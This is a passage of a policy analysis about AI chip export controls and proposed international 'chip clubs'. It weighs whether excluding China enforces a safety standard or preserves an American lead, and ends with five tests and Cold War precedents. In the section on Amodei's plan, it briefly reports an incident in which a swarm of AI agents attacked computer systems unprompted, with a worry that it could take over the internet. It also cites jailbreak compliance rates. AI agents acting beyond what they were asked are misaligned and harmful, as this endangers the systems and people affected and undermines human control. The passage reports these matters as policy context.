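Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The NPT restricts members from exporting nuclear material or processing equipment to states that do not comply with International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safeguards. Members of the chip agreement would not sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to states that failed inspections by Belfield's proposed AI agency. They could reassess an excluded state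 if it came into compliance.

Belfield would build the agreement in stages, starting from the controls that the United States and its allies already have. Members would first set up a chip registry, then audit sellers at random, and later require security features in the chips. They would tie access to the safety standard only in the last stage.

This order is practical because the suppliers already cooperate on controls and would not have to agree on a safety standard before starting. But the members would be able to exclude others before they had offered anyone terms for joining. Until the last stage, an excluded government would have only the members' promise that those terms were coming. The members might also come to prefer keeping the controls without offering terms.

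Members would have a selfish reason to support the standard. A country that regulates its own AI companies does not want them undercut by a "compute haven", Belfield's term for a state that attracts developers by leaving them unregulated. Belfield still expects some resentment. Critics of the NPT say it unfairly divides the world into states that are allowed a dangerous capability and states that are not, and large chip importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates could make a similar complaint.

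The nuclear precedent also shows that withholding benefits can fail. The IAEA suspended its technical assistance to North Korea in June 1994, as Hathaway and Shapiro note, and North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Its government valued the bomb far more than the help it lost. If the Chinese government came to value advanced AI as highly, no realistic supply of chips would persuade it to accept strict limits.

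### What the proposals offer China

Of these proposals, China fits most naturally into the one from Trager and colleagues. They expect large states such as the United States and China to build capable AI regulators of their own, and they propose that the organisation's board represent the states with the most advanced AI industries. They accept that a smaller group of aligned countries could start sooner and share information more freely, but think other countries would then see the standard as less legitimate and be less likely to comply with it.

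O'Keefe's proposal, Chips for Peace, leaves open whether only democracies could join. O'Keefe wrote in July 2024 that China had shown some early willingness to prevent an AI catastrophe and was also trying to build an independent chip industry. If it succeeded, Chips for Peace would be "seriously weakened unless China was admitted".

Belfield thinks the most likely result is an agency of US allies that excludes China, because of the general hostility between Washington and Beijing, China's objections to the chip controls, and allied fears of Chinese espionage. Belfield still considers the Secure Chips Agreement less hostile than the controls in force in 2024, which cut off all of China's access to advanced chips, because the agreement would give China a way to get the restrictions loosened.

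That comparison holds only if a certificate would get China the chips, and two of the proposals give China reason to doubt that it would. Trager and colleagues say in a footnote that certification would probably be necessary but not sufficient for buying chips, since existing export restrictions seem to depend on other factors too. Belfield also proposes a joint AI project of the United States and its allies, which could eventually get priority access to the newest chips, or even buy all of them. Belfield thinks adversaries are unlikely to be invited, and says both this project and the Secure Chips Agreement would continue to keep China from competing at the frontier.

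A Chinese official who read those passages could conclude that p, the chance of admission, was close to zero, and that complying would be pointless however valuable the chips were. To make the offer believable, the selling states would have to commit in advance to approving civilian sales to any certified state.

CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered species, lets a country outside it trade with members if the country supplies documents equivalent to those the treaty requires. When the treaty's governing bodies recommend suspending trade with a country for violations, they withdraw the recommendation as soon as the country complies, according to Hathaway and Shapiro. Members can fairly easily promise to resume trade in parrots and orchids, but an American president would find it much harder to promise to sell China the best AI chips if it complied, and to keep that promise during a crisis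 over Taiwan.

### Who would write the standard

The United States and its partners are the states that could start a chip club, so China's rivals would write the rules it had to meet. Those rules could be unfair to China without mentioning it. For example, if American companies had already trained very large models, a limit on new training runs would protect their lead while appearing to treat everyone alike.

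Trager and colleagues propose reducing the problem by giving rivals a share of control. The IAEA reserves board seats for the ten countries that currently have the most advanced nuclear technology, and an AI organisation could do something similar while also representing less advanced states and independent experts. Aviation gives some reason to hope that China would cooperate. It recognises foreign flight-crew licences only if they meet ICAO's minimum standards, so it is willing to apply an international standard when it has an interest in doing so.

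But the major powers agree much more about aviation than about AI. Trager and colleagues concede that the permanent members of the UN Security Council all want safe flights and few new nuclear powers, whereas their interests in AI partly diverge. The organisation could deadlock if China sat on its board, as the Kimberley Process did over Russia, but Beijing would see a board that excluded China as a committee of competitors.

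A simple, measurable standard would help, because it leaves a hostile judge less discretion. Hathaway and Shapiro observe that members of CITES turn away undocumented plants and animals without waiting for a ruling, and that clear public standards keep this practice under control. Inspectors can likewise count chips or estimate the size of a training run with little discretion. Deciding whether a developer has shown its system to be safe takes far more judgement. A compute limit may be only loosely related to danger, but rivals could at least apply it to one another.

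Even a fair rule might bind the sellers less than the buyers. Hathaway and Shapiro point out that the more a state contributes to a group, the more the others lose by excluding it. After Antigua won a WTO case against American restrictions on internet gambling, an arbitrator allowed it to suspend $21 million a year of its obligations to the United States. Antigua had not suspended any when Hathaway and Shapiro wrote, probably in part because it bought 58% of its imports from the United States. If a chip club expelled the United States, the other members would lose access to most of the leading chip designs. They could punish China for a violation far more easily than they could punish the United States, and China would know this before it joined.

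### If China can make its own chips

In September 2024, Belfield relied on assessments that Chinese self-sufficiency in advanced chips was "years if not decades away". But by 2025 Huawei was already supplying a small share of the world's AI chips, and every chip China makes for itself raises its replacement share. Better algorithms would have a similar effect by letting China do more with the chips it had. Belfield's agreement is the most exposed to this problem because it relies almost entirely on withholding chips.

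Exclusion can still enforce a standard when the replacement share is fairly high, if complying costs little enough. In the invented example, access is worth $100 billion a year to a large power, so a replacement share of 90% still leaves a loss of $10 billion. That power would accept any standard that cost it less, if it was sure of admission. Compliance might cost China relatively little, because it already regulates generative AI and, according to Belfield, a draft Chinese AI law uses a compute threshold to determine which models need extra scrutiny. China might therefore accept a standard that required little more than reporting, testing and secure data centres. A ban on building more capable systems would cost far more, and the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues to prevent superintelligence needs China as a party from the start.

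Even if China no longer needed foreign chips, import restrictions would keep some pressure on it, provided members could enforce them. O'Keefe's simpler answer is to admit China if its chip industry succeeds. But by then the members would have less leverage, and China could hold out for a weaker standard.

On this view, the members should make their offer while China still wants their chips. Joining would not necessarily stop China from catching up. The members could expel China later, so its government would have good reason to keep building its own chip factories after joining, and with each new factory, China would lose less by leaving.

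## The case for using exclusion to keep China behind

Some people would deny China AI chips even if it declared its data centres and admitted inspectors. They think the United States and its allies must stay ahead while AI becomes powerful enough to shift the military balance. Most of them argue for tighter export controls and rarely mention a trading club, but a club that never certified China would give them much of what they want.

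Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes the case at length. Anthropic competes with Chinese AI companies, so it could gain commercially from the policy it recommends. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, combines the argument with a plan to slow AI development at home.

### Why the lead matters now

Anthropic estimates that American models are at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones. It thinks Chinese labs have the talent, energy and data to compete but lack the chips. Feith (2026), a former White House official, likewise told a Senate committee that compute was likely to be the decisive factor. He said Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times more powerful than Huawei's best.

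A lead in chips can grow into a lead in research. A lab with more compute can run more experiments, so it finds more ways to get a better model out of the same chips. The effect gets stronger once AI systems do the research, because the researchers themselves then run on chips. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts American compute at about nine times China's. If both countries devoted the same fraction of their compute to AI researchers, the United States could run 90,000 AI researchers for every 10,000 in China.

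Supporters of this view expect the decisive period to be short. Anthropic thinks the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if they acted now, but that the opportunity may soon pass. In June 2026, Amodei compared a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War.

Anthropic wants democracies to hold the lead because powerful AI could do the work of surveillance and repression for authoritarian governments. Those governments have always needed people for that work, which limits how far they can go. Amodei does not fully trust democratic governments either. The June essay proposes banning the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons in the United States and requiring other members of a democratic coalition to adopt similar safeguards.

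There is decent but indirect evidence that a shortage of chips holds China back. Executives at leading Chinese labs call the shortage a main constraint, yet their models have stayed close to American ones. Anthropic says this is because the labs use smuggled chips, rent foreign data centres, and train their models on the outputs of American models (distillation). If so, closing those routes would widen the gap. It would achieve less if Chinese labs have kept up mainly because their researchers are good. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much each explanation contributes.

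### How a lead could make AI safer

Denying chips to Chinese labs limits the models they can train and the experiments they can run, so they fall further behind. Anthropic argues that when American and Chinese labs are close, companies feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of losing. With a wider gap, American companies could spend more time on safety and still be ahead.

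Suppose, with invented numbers, that making a new generation of models safe takes nine extra months. If American labs are six months ahead, a Chinese lab that skips the work will overtake them. If the American labs are 18 months ahead, they will finish the work with nine months to spare. The argument assumes that they would use the time for safety, but they could use it to extend their lead instead.

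A lead would also keep the most capable models away from the developers that supporters of exclusion trust least. Anthropic reports that only three of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. American government testers found that a DeepSeek model, R1-0528, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when they used a common jailbreaking method, compared with 8% for American models. Chinese labs also often release their model weights, which lets anyone remove the safeguards. These figures are a fair reason to worry about misuse, but they are weak evidence of whether a lab could keep control of a far more capable system.

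Finally, Anthropic supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety, and expects them to go best when the United States is far ahead.

### What Amodei asks for and rules out

Amodei's plan to slow down was partly a response to a failure at an American company. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes an incident at OpenAI in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems without being asked to. Amodei worried that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within six to 12 months. The other reason for the plan was that AI had begun to help build its own successors faster.

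The September essay proposes "pacing", which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities enough for safety work to keep up. Each leading company would first give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from their governments. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

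Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines American legislation to put this into practice. It would require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, and set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. A government agency could also block models that reached certain capabilities without matching safeguards. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Amodei prefers this to capping the compute used for research. It may well be the better rule, but rivals would find it harder to apply to one another than a compute cap.

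In his September essay, Amodei asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them. He also asked for a crackdown on smuggling and on remote access to data centres outside China, according to Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026). *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (Global Times, 2026) reported that he expected these and related measures, if done well, to widen the American lead significantly over the next three to five years.

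*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the November essay supports three bills in Congress. The MATCH Act would press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. The AI OVERWATCH Act would give Congress a say over exports of advanced chips, and the Chip Security Act would require exported chips to have a safeguard against smuggling.

In the November essay, Amodei rejects stopping or pausing AI development as infeasible and undesirable, partly on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The essay also calls for the United States to seek coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". That wording leaves little room for offering China chips in return for cooperation.

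Amodei's position is less absolute over the long run. The coalition proposed in the June essay would share chips and chipmaking equipment among its members and deny them to adversaries. It would start with democracies and gradually admit other countries that met its standards, ideally until the whole world had joined. But members would have to reject AI-powered repression as well as manage the risks of AI. China could therefore qualify only by changing how it governs, and the Communist Party is unlikely to give up tools that help it stay in power just to get chips.

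Slowing down at home uses up some of the American lead, so the plan relies on chip controls to preserve enough of it to keep the United States ahead. Parrack thinks the United States can slow down and stay ahead because its real advantage is its stock of compute, which does not shrink when a lab delays a model. If the controls failed, however, American labs would be holding back while Chinese labs acquired the chips to catch up.

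### The argument against selling the H200

In January 2026 the US government moved to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a chip from the generation before Blackwell. The new rules also let the government collect a 25% fee from exporters, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress wants veto power over Trump administration for AI chip exports*. Amodei called the policy "crazy" and compared it to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026) reported.

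Critics mainly argue that these sales relieve the shortage that keeps Chinese labs behind. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of supplying controlled American chips "huge, really huge". Feith's comparison probably overstates what each H200 would add, because it uses Nvidia's leading chips, but a large enough order would still help Chinese labs.

Selling chips to China could also help it compete abroad. In Anthropic's pessimistic scenario for 2028, Chinese companies meet demand at home partly with American chips, which frees older chips for Huawei and Alibaba data centres in other countries. And while chips are scarce, sales to China leave fewer for American customers.

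One argument for selling is that Chinese companies will put less effort into replacing American chips if they can buy them. The executive whom Anthropic quotes dismissed the idea that imports would slow China's progress towards self-sufficiency. The Chinese government may be less sure, because Lawfare reports that it has both approved imports of the chips and limited them. It would have little reason to limit useful chips unless it saw some harm in buying them, and an obvious possibility is that imports would weaken the domestic chip industry.

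Even the proposed restrictions would let China buy some AI chips. The version of the AI OVERWATCH Act that Tom's Hardware describes would still let Nvidia and AMD sell weaker chips, such as Nvidia's H20, without a licence to Chinese buyers that the US government had not blacklisted. Faster chips would need approval from both Congress and the Commerce Department.

### What a certificate would add

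The United States can refuse to sell its own chips without a club. It has more trouble controlling what other countries sell, where chips go after a sale, and who rents them. A certificate could help with all three, even if China never received one.

American controls work much better if allied suppliers adopt them too. CNAS (2026) argues that allies could bear the lost sales of chipmaking equipment because demand for AI chips is growing so fast, and that a clear, shared plan would help persuade them. The MATCH Act would add pressure. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The MATCH Act Is the Missing Piece*, the United States would negotiate first and then, if allies delayed, apply its own rules to foreign-made products that rely on American technology. The foundation, a Washington think tank, also prefers controls on whole countries, because Chinese buyers can evade a blacklist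 by setting up new companies. A certificate would give allied governments a common rule to defend at home. A Dutch minister, for example, could more easily justify refusing sales to every uncertified state than refusing them to China at Washington's request.

Certification could also make chips easier to track. Anthropic notes that American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. The Chip Security Act would address such cases by requiring a safeguard such as location checks or periodic audits at the buyer's site. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who claims no legal expertise, points out that the March version allows the Commerce Department a year to impose the requirement, and that predictable audits would give a smuggler time to hide the evidence. Nuclear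 inspectors use short-notice visits to prevent this. An exporter has no power to inspect a foreign buyer without warning, but a government that wanted a certificate could agree to let the club's inspectors do so.

A certificate might help most in third countries. Anthropic cites reports that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models on controlled American chips in Southeast Asian data centres. Current controls do not prevent this because American law covers selling the chips but not renting them out. A club could refuse to certify any state whose data centres rented large amounts of compute to uncertified countries. The host government would then have to choose between its Chinese customers and its own supply of chips.

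The participation condition, p × A × (1 − r) > K, could easily hold for that government. It would have a good chance of admission and few other sources of chips, and its compliance cost would be mainly lost rent. China would have no chance of admission, so its p would be zero. This kind of club would therefore enforce a ban on China through incentives for third countries.

### A rival with no reason to comply

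One objection is that China would have no reason to make its AI safer if nothing it did could get it the chips. It might even cooperate less, because inspections would show its rivals how well the ban was working. China's commerce ministry called Amodei's September essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI", Stan reported. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, told Global Times that Amodei contradicted himself by asking for cooperation with China while trying to hold it back.

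Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, supports putting pressure on China but argues that it will not agree to slow down on terms that keep it permanently in second place. Salib would have the United States threaten to throttle trade unless China agrees to a mutual deal.

People who want to preserve the lead can reply that they want exclusion to limit what China can build, and never expected it to win China's compliance. The hypothetical state ends up 70,000 chips a year short, even after making and smuggling some. That shortfall achieves their aim even if the state still refuses the safety standard, and stopping the smugglers could deprive it of another 10,000. A club with this aim also never has to judge whether the state is telling the truth about its data centres.

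This is a good reply as long as the replacement share stays low, but exclusion gives China a reason to raise that share. Anthropic doubts that the controls have made much difference to China's efforts to build a domestic chip industry, since Beijing's main programmes for doing so began years earlier. China wanted its own chips anyway, but the controls may still have increased its companies' demand for them.

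The reply also doesn't address the compute China keeps. Chinese labs could still cause an accident with it, and preventing that would require their government's cooperation. Anthropic expects a large lead to give the United States leverage over Beijing, but leverage requires something to offer or threaten, and this camp has already decided to withhold the chips. The United States could offer to slow its own development further if China did the same. That would be hard to reconcile with keeping "as large of a lead as possible", the goal that Chhabra (2025), Anthropic's head of national security policy, put to the Senate.

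## The case that a club without China defeats its purpose

If the members of a chip club never certify China, the Chinese government keeps the compute it already has and gains no new reason to limit how Chinese companies use it. Some people conclude that such a club could not achieve its purpose, but they disagree about what that purpose is. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, want to stop everyone from building superintelligence. The chief executive of Nvidia wants the world's AI to run on American chips. The Chinese government wants a say in writing the rules. MIRI's position would rule out much of what Nvidia wants to sell.

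### A ban that has to cover China

MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, is based on the claim that nobody yet knows how to control an AI much smarter than people, so a single one built anywhere could kill everyone. A ban that covered only the cautious countries would therefore not protect them. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but let everyone else carry on, another developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

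People who want to keep China behind would answer that tighter chip controls can stretch those six months to a year or two. But Scher and colleagues think the safety work could take decades, and no plausible lead lasts that long. The dispute over China therefore depends partly on how technically hard it is to make very capable AI safe. Anyone who expects the work to take about a year can reasonably prefer to keep China behind.

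The draft would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about three times as many to train its V3 model, so Chinese labs would have to give up training runs of a size they have already completed. American labs would have to stop too, and Scher and colleagues count the loss of the United States' lead among the drawbacks of their plan.

An offer of chips probably would not persuade China to accept such a strict standard. But China would also be buying American restraint. Call the yearly value of that restraint to China B. If China is sure of admission, it gains by signing when

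A × (1 − r) + B > K.

The hypothetical large power in the diamond comparison refused to join because compliance would cost it $40 billion a year and exclusion would cost it $30 billion. It would join if it valued limits on its rivals at more than $10 billion a year.

Other members' restraint gives China a reason to join the club only if that restraint depends on China joining. When a club starts without China, its members have already decided how far to limit themselves, and China benefits whether it joins or not. MIRI's plan needs both the United States and China from the start, so that each can offer its own restraint in return for the other's.

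The size of B depends on how dangerous the Chinese government thinks American AI is. Scher and colleagues judged in 2025 that neither government was worried enough to agree to a halt. In September 2026 a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called for stronger safeguards to prevent AI from getting out of control, according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026). That call falls far short of agreeing to stop training large models.

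### Rules for outsiders and leavers

MIRI's draft would itself create a strict trading club. A technical body would track all sales of AI chips, normally approving those between members and refusing those to outsiders. Outsiders would also need the body's authorisation to buy other fairly advanced chips, even those unrelated to AI.

Under this plan, an outsider could not escape the rules by making its own chips, though it could under most of the other proposals. Members could respond to a dangerous project with sanctions, then sabotage, and as a last resort military strikes on data centres, which goes well beyond outcasting. A small state might believe the threat, but a nuclear-armed power probably would not. If China stayed out, the members would have no convincing way to stop it, so the plan depends on China agreeing to join.

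Countries outside the club would still have one source of compute, because they could rent chips in member countries. The treaty notes published online with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book that argues for a halt to advanced AI development, would allow this since inspectors would already be watching those chips. Members could end the rentals if monitoring proved too weak.

The rules on chipmaking equipment are stricter, to guard against a state that joins, equips its factories and leaves. The United States and China would initially make up the council that runs the agreement, and both would have to approve every transfer of equipment, even between members. The United States could therefore sell China chips while refusing it ASML's EUV machines. But China could block ASML's deliveries to TSMC's factories in Taiwan and Arizona, which any American government would be reluctant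 to accept.

A member that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. A government leaving to build a forbidden system would have strong reason to refuse, and Scher and colleagues concede that sanctions did not stop North Korea.

### Selling chips to keep China dependent

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, opposes a complete ban on chip sales to China because he thinks it would push the country to build up its own industry. ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) reported that he repeated the argument to Congress in December 2026. On this view, Chinese companies that can buy American chips will come to depend on them, but under a ban they would buy from Huawei, which could use the money to improve its chips.

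If Huang is right, a club that excludes China uses up its leverage at the start, because companies that have already switched to Huawei no longer have reason to fear losing American chips.

Huang would keep China as a customer for some chips while the United States stayed ahead. In his written testimony to the Senate, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said that the United States should always get the most advanced chips first, and more of them than any other country.

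Nvidia would profit from this policy. In 2025 its CEO, Jensen Huang, complained that China's $50 billion AI market was effectively closed to American companies. At the Senate hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of spending years raising Nvidia's profits by putting national security at risk (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Senators also questioned him about Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips and may have diverted some to China. Huang testified that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips.

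People who don't sell chips make a similar argument. Mueller, who directs the Internet Governance Project, says in *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder* that Chinese companies were willing customers for American chips, and that cutting them off helps the Communist Party achieve the self-sufficiency it wants. Mueller also denies that AI is a weapon or that there is a race to win, so would presumably see little need for a chip club, with or without China.

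The main reply, which Anthropic also makes, is that Beijing wants its own chips whatever Washington does. Mueller's own article mentions a $47 billion Chinese chip fund launched in May 2024 and official pressure on companies not to buy from Nvidia. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 analysis of American technology controls, also expects Beijing to persist with self-reliance. The fund is weak evidence on its own, because it came after the 2022 export controls and may partly be a response to them. Beijing may also be slower to replace American chips if it has to pressure companies not to buy them than if those companies cannot buy them at all.

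Rhodium Group's scenarios show how much of its lead in compute the United States could lose by trying to keep China dependent on American chips. In one, the United States lets Chinese companies rent its chips through American cloud companies. In the other, it stops smuggling and unapproved renting, and withdraws permission to sell China the H200. The table gives American compute in 2030 as a multiple of all the compute available to Chinese companies.

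| American policy | China's chip production grows slowly | China's chip production grows fast |
|---|---|---|
| Renting through American companies | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict controls | 17 times | 5 times |

If American policy has no effect on China's chip production, strict controls leave the United States further ahead in both columns. If Huang is entirely right that controls make Chinese production grow fast and access keeps it slow, the United States has five times China's compute in 2030 under either policy. Access would not increase that lead, but more of China's compute would come from American chips, and Washington could threaten to cut off the supply.

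That threat would help a safety club only if the members were willing to carry it out when China broke the standard. Sellers that feared losing the market would hesitate, and each interruption would give Chinese companies another reason to switch. In November 2026 Huang resigned over a scandal, and before he returned 11 days later, Nvidia announced that it was no longer shipping the H200 to China. Chinese buyers had lost their supply because of a crisis at an American company, which made depending on it look riskier. In *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, Tao (2026) reports that Ma Jihua, a Chinese telecoms analyst, said a long halt could speed up the move to domestic chips.

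Leverage over chips may also be shrinking for reasons unrelated to sales policy. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) points to widespread smuggling and more efficient algorithms. It adds that countries increasingly compete over how widely people use AI, and that widespread use often relies on smaller models and fewer advanced chips. The article accepts that controls limit Chinese companies' compute but says DeepSeek made highly competitive models anyway.

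Chatham House, a London think tank, recommends that the United States and its partners add further controls, such as checks on who rents compute and limits on how people use powerful models. That recommendation gives little support to people who want China in the club. But if chips are losing their value as leverage, that is another reason to make China an offer soon.

### China's objection to exclusive groupings

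In August 2026 Lin Jian, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, said that China firmly opposed "camp-based confrontation" and that every country had the right to choose its partners, according to Xinhua's *China opposes camp-based confrontation on AI* (2026). He was answering a reporter's question about an American plan to tell the countries in its AI Opportunity Partnership that they could not also belong to duplicative initiatives. China has its own body to offer those countries, the World AI Cooperation Organization.

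In September, Guo was replying to American technology leaders' calls for a slowdown. He said that no country or company could develop effective solutions alone, and that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI. Global Times' *AI should not be owned by major countries* (2026) reported that another spokesperson, Mao Ning, had called in June for a "non-discriminatory environment for AI development".

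China has an interest in these principles, because a country short of advanced chips gains from a rule against discriminating between buyers. The principles also allow some kinds of club, since members that sold to any state that passed an inspection, including China, could reasonably call their rules non-discriminatory. But Lin also asked for respect for every country's "digital sovereignty", and Beijing could use that phrase to refuse foreign inspectors, even from a club it had helped to found.

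The objection has practical force because inspectors cannot certify a country that will not let them in, and Beijing is unlikely to open its largest data centres to an agency its rivals control. Other governments may also have doubts. Chatham House warns that unpredictable American policy gives even friendly states reason to be wary of relying on AI systems they do not control. If some of them refused to choose between Washington and Beijing, the club would have fewer members and China would have more places to buy or rent chips.

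Making the United Nations the main channel would address the complaint that the club divides countries into camps, but it could make the standard very hard to agree on. If the standard needed the Security Council's approval, for example, the United States, China or Russia could veto it, and the club could deadlock as the Kimberley Process did over Russia.

### Making China a founder

MIRI's draft gives China the strongest position of any of these designs. China and the United States would both have to approve every council decision, and either could veto the technical body's decisions. China would therefore have little reason to complain that its rivals had written the rules.

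It could also stop the rules from changing. The head of the technical body could tighten some limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both powers approved it. Both would also have to approve any short-notice inspection of a suspected secret site, so China or the United States could block one on its own territory. To make up for this, Scher and colleagues rely partly on both countries' intelligence services, which would keep looking for violations and would receive everything the technical body collected. But even if one country discovered that the other was cheating, it might still be unable to get an inspection approved.

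Critics of admission worry that China would receive valuable chips before anyone could trust it. The draft reduces that danger by keeping large groups of chips in monitored buildings and banning large training runs. Under those rules, Chinese companies could use new chips mainly to run existing models and train small ones. In 2025, when Scher and colleagues wrote, existing models did not seem able to advance AI research much. By 2026, according to Amodei, AI had begun to help build its successors. A government secretly breaking the draft's ban on AI research could therefore gain from chips used only to run existing models.

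### Inspection before trade

The United States and China could inspect each other before either sold the other anything. Under MIRI's draft, American and Chinese inspectors at a data centre would both have to give written approval for any training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations. Sixteen H100 chips can perform 10²² operations in about a week.

Scher and colleagues also sketch a slower path to their treaty. The two governments would start with a joint declaration and limited disclosures about their chips. Later, they would confidentially tell each other where their data centres were and what their most consequential AI systems could do, and would announce very large training runs in advance. Finally, they would test ways to verify how chips were being used and negotiate binding limits. The United States could keep its chip controls during the early steps. Scher and colleagues recommend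 keeping advanced chip production in a small group of countries while governments prepare for an agreement, so they disagree with anyone who would help China build its own supply chain.

This order protects the American advantage in chips, but the inspectors who approve a training run would see its code and data. The draft forbids them to carry away data or storage devices, and allows more automated monitoring at sensitive sites. The inspectors would still remember what they saw, and the country with the better methods would have more to lose.

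China may also question what it gains from the early steps, since its disclosures would show its rivals how well the chip controls were working. The United States would have to disclose the same things but could still buy all the chips it could afford.

### Chips in return for verification

The members could sell China a limited number of chips after each step, for example 10,000 after every successful six-month round of inspections. If China expelled the inspectors after two years, it would keep 40,000 chips, which would gradually go out of date. The members would know before each sale how much they stood to lose. With batches that small, though, China might decide that the chips were not worth the intrusion.

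Technical limits could make larger sales safer. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* describes chips with a built-in limit on how many operations they can perform, and others that work only within a fixed group, so that a buyer could not link thousands together for a large training run. Scher and colleagues suggest a version of offline licensing that would require several countries to approve each renewal.

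Scher and colleagues think it would take two to five years to develop controls that could withstand a capable government that feared getting caught. Beijing would also be buying chips that foreign governments could switch off, which is the kind of dependence it is trying to escape. To even this out, the draft's notes mention letting each power permanently shut down the other's chip clusters, which would require Washington to give China a switch for American data centres.

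Renting avoids some of these problems, because the chips stay in the seller's country. If China broke the rules, members could end its access the same day. But members could not recover models that Chinese companies had already trained and copied home, so they would need to monitor what those companies trained as well as how much compute they rented.

American policy has recently moved in the other direction. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule barring Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips in other countries, which earlier controls had allowed. China's commerce ministry objected the next day, Tao reported. Beijing evidently values rented compute, and Washington could offer to restore some access in return for inspections, without shipping any chips to China.

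## Whether such a club is enforcement or an export-control bloc

If Washington restored China's access to rented compute in return for inspections, it would be using that access to enforce a standard. Withholding the compute whatever the inspectors found would be an export control. Officials can call either policy a safety measure, and members of the same club may want different things from it, so the club's rules, which are easier to check, are a better guide than stated motives.

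The five tests below were devised for this report to distinguish enforcement from an export-control bloc. No treaty or published proposal uses them as a set. Each concerns something an excluded government could find out before deciding whether to comply.

### Five tests

The first test is whether the club excludes a state for its conduct or its identity. The Chinese government can open its data centres to inspectors, but no change in conduct would satisfy a rule based on identity. If exclusion depends on conduct, the members would refuse chips to France if it did what China does, and sell to China if it did what France does. A rule can also single out a country without naming it, as a ban on sales to one-party states with more than a billion people would single out China.

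The second is whether an excluded state has a real way in. Members might exclude a state for its conduct and still give it no means of showing that the conduct has changed. That state would have almost no chance of admission and would gain nothing by complying. A real way in requires published terms, a body that accepts applications, and a decision within a reasonable time. The best evidence of one is that a state the members distrusted has already used it.

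Members should also bear the same duties. If the sellers exempted their own labs, the standard would restrain only the buyers, and an accident at an American lab would be as likely as before. The same duties can still require more work from some members. Under one rule for all large data centres, the United States would have to open far more buildings to inspection than Portugal.

The fourth test is who judges compliance. A government that competes with China should not decide alone whether China has failed an inspection. An independent inspectorate is better, and so is a rule simple enough to leave little room for judgement. Giving the accused country's allies a vote makes the process fairer but can let them block a decision, as Russia's allies did in the Kimberley Process.

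The last is what ends the exclusion. Unlike a way in, which is for newcomers, this applies to a state that the members shut out and that has since put things right. The default matters a great deal. If exclusion lapses unless the members vote to extend it, a hostile member needs support from others to keep the state out, but if it continues until every member agrees to lift it, one hostile member can block the state's return indefinitely.

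The first two tests matter most, because exclusion that fails either one cannot change a government's behaviour, however fair the judge is. The other three mostly affect whether a government would trust an offer whose terms looked good. Whether failure is a flaw depends on the goal, since people who want to keep China behind want an arrangement that fails the first test. The same arrangement can pass for Malaysia and fail for China, so the tests have to be applied separately for each excluded state.

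### Two older cases

CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, is the clearest example of an export-control bloc. From 1950 the United States and its allies, 17 countries by the end, met in Paris to agree on military and industrial goods that none of them would sell to communist countries without the others' consent. The members used the same lists but enforced them unevenly. In the 1980s a Japanese and a Norwegian company sold the Soviet Union equipment for making quieter submarine propellers. The Soviet government could not get off the target list by good conduct, and it had no say in who was on it. The members relaxed the rules for China in the 1980s, mainly because China had become useful against the Soviet Union. Exclusion ended with a change of political system. In 1992 the members stopped treating Hungary as a restricted destination, after it left the Soviet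 bloc and set up its own export controls, and in 1994 they dissolved CoCom. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, admitted Russia but not China.

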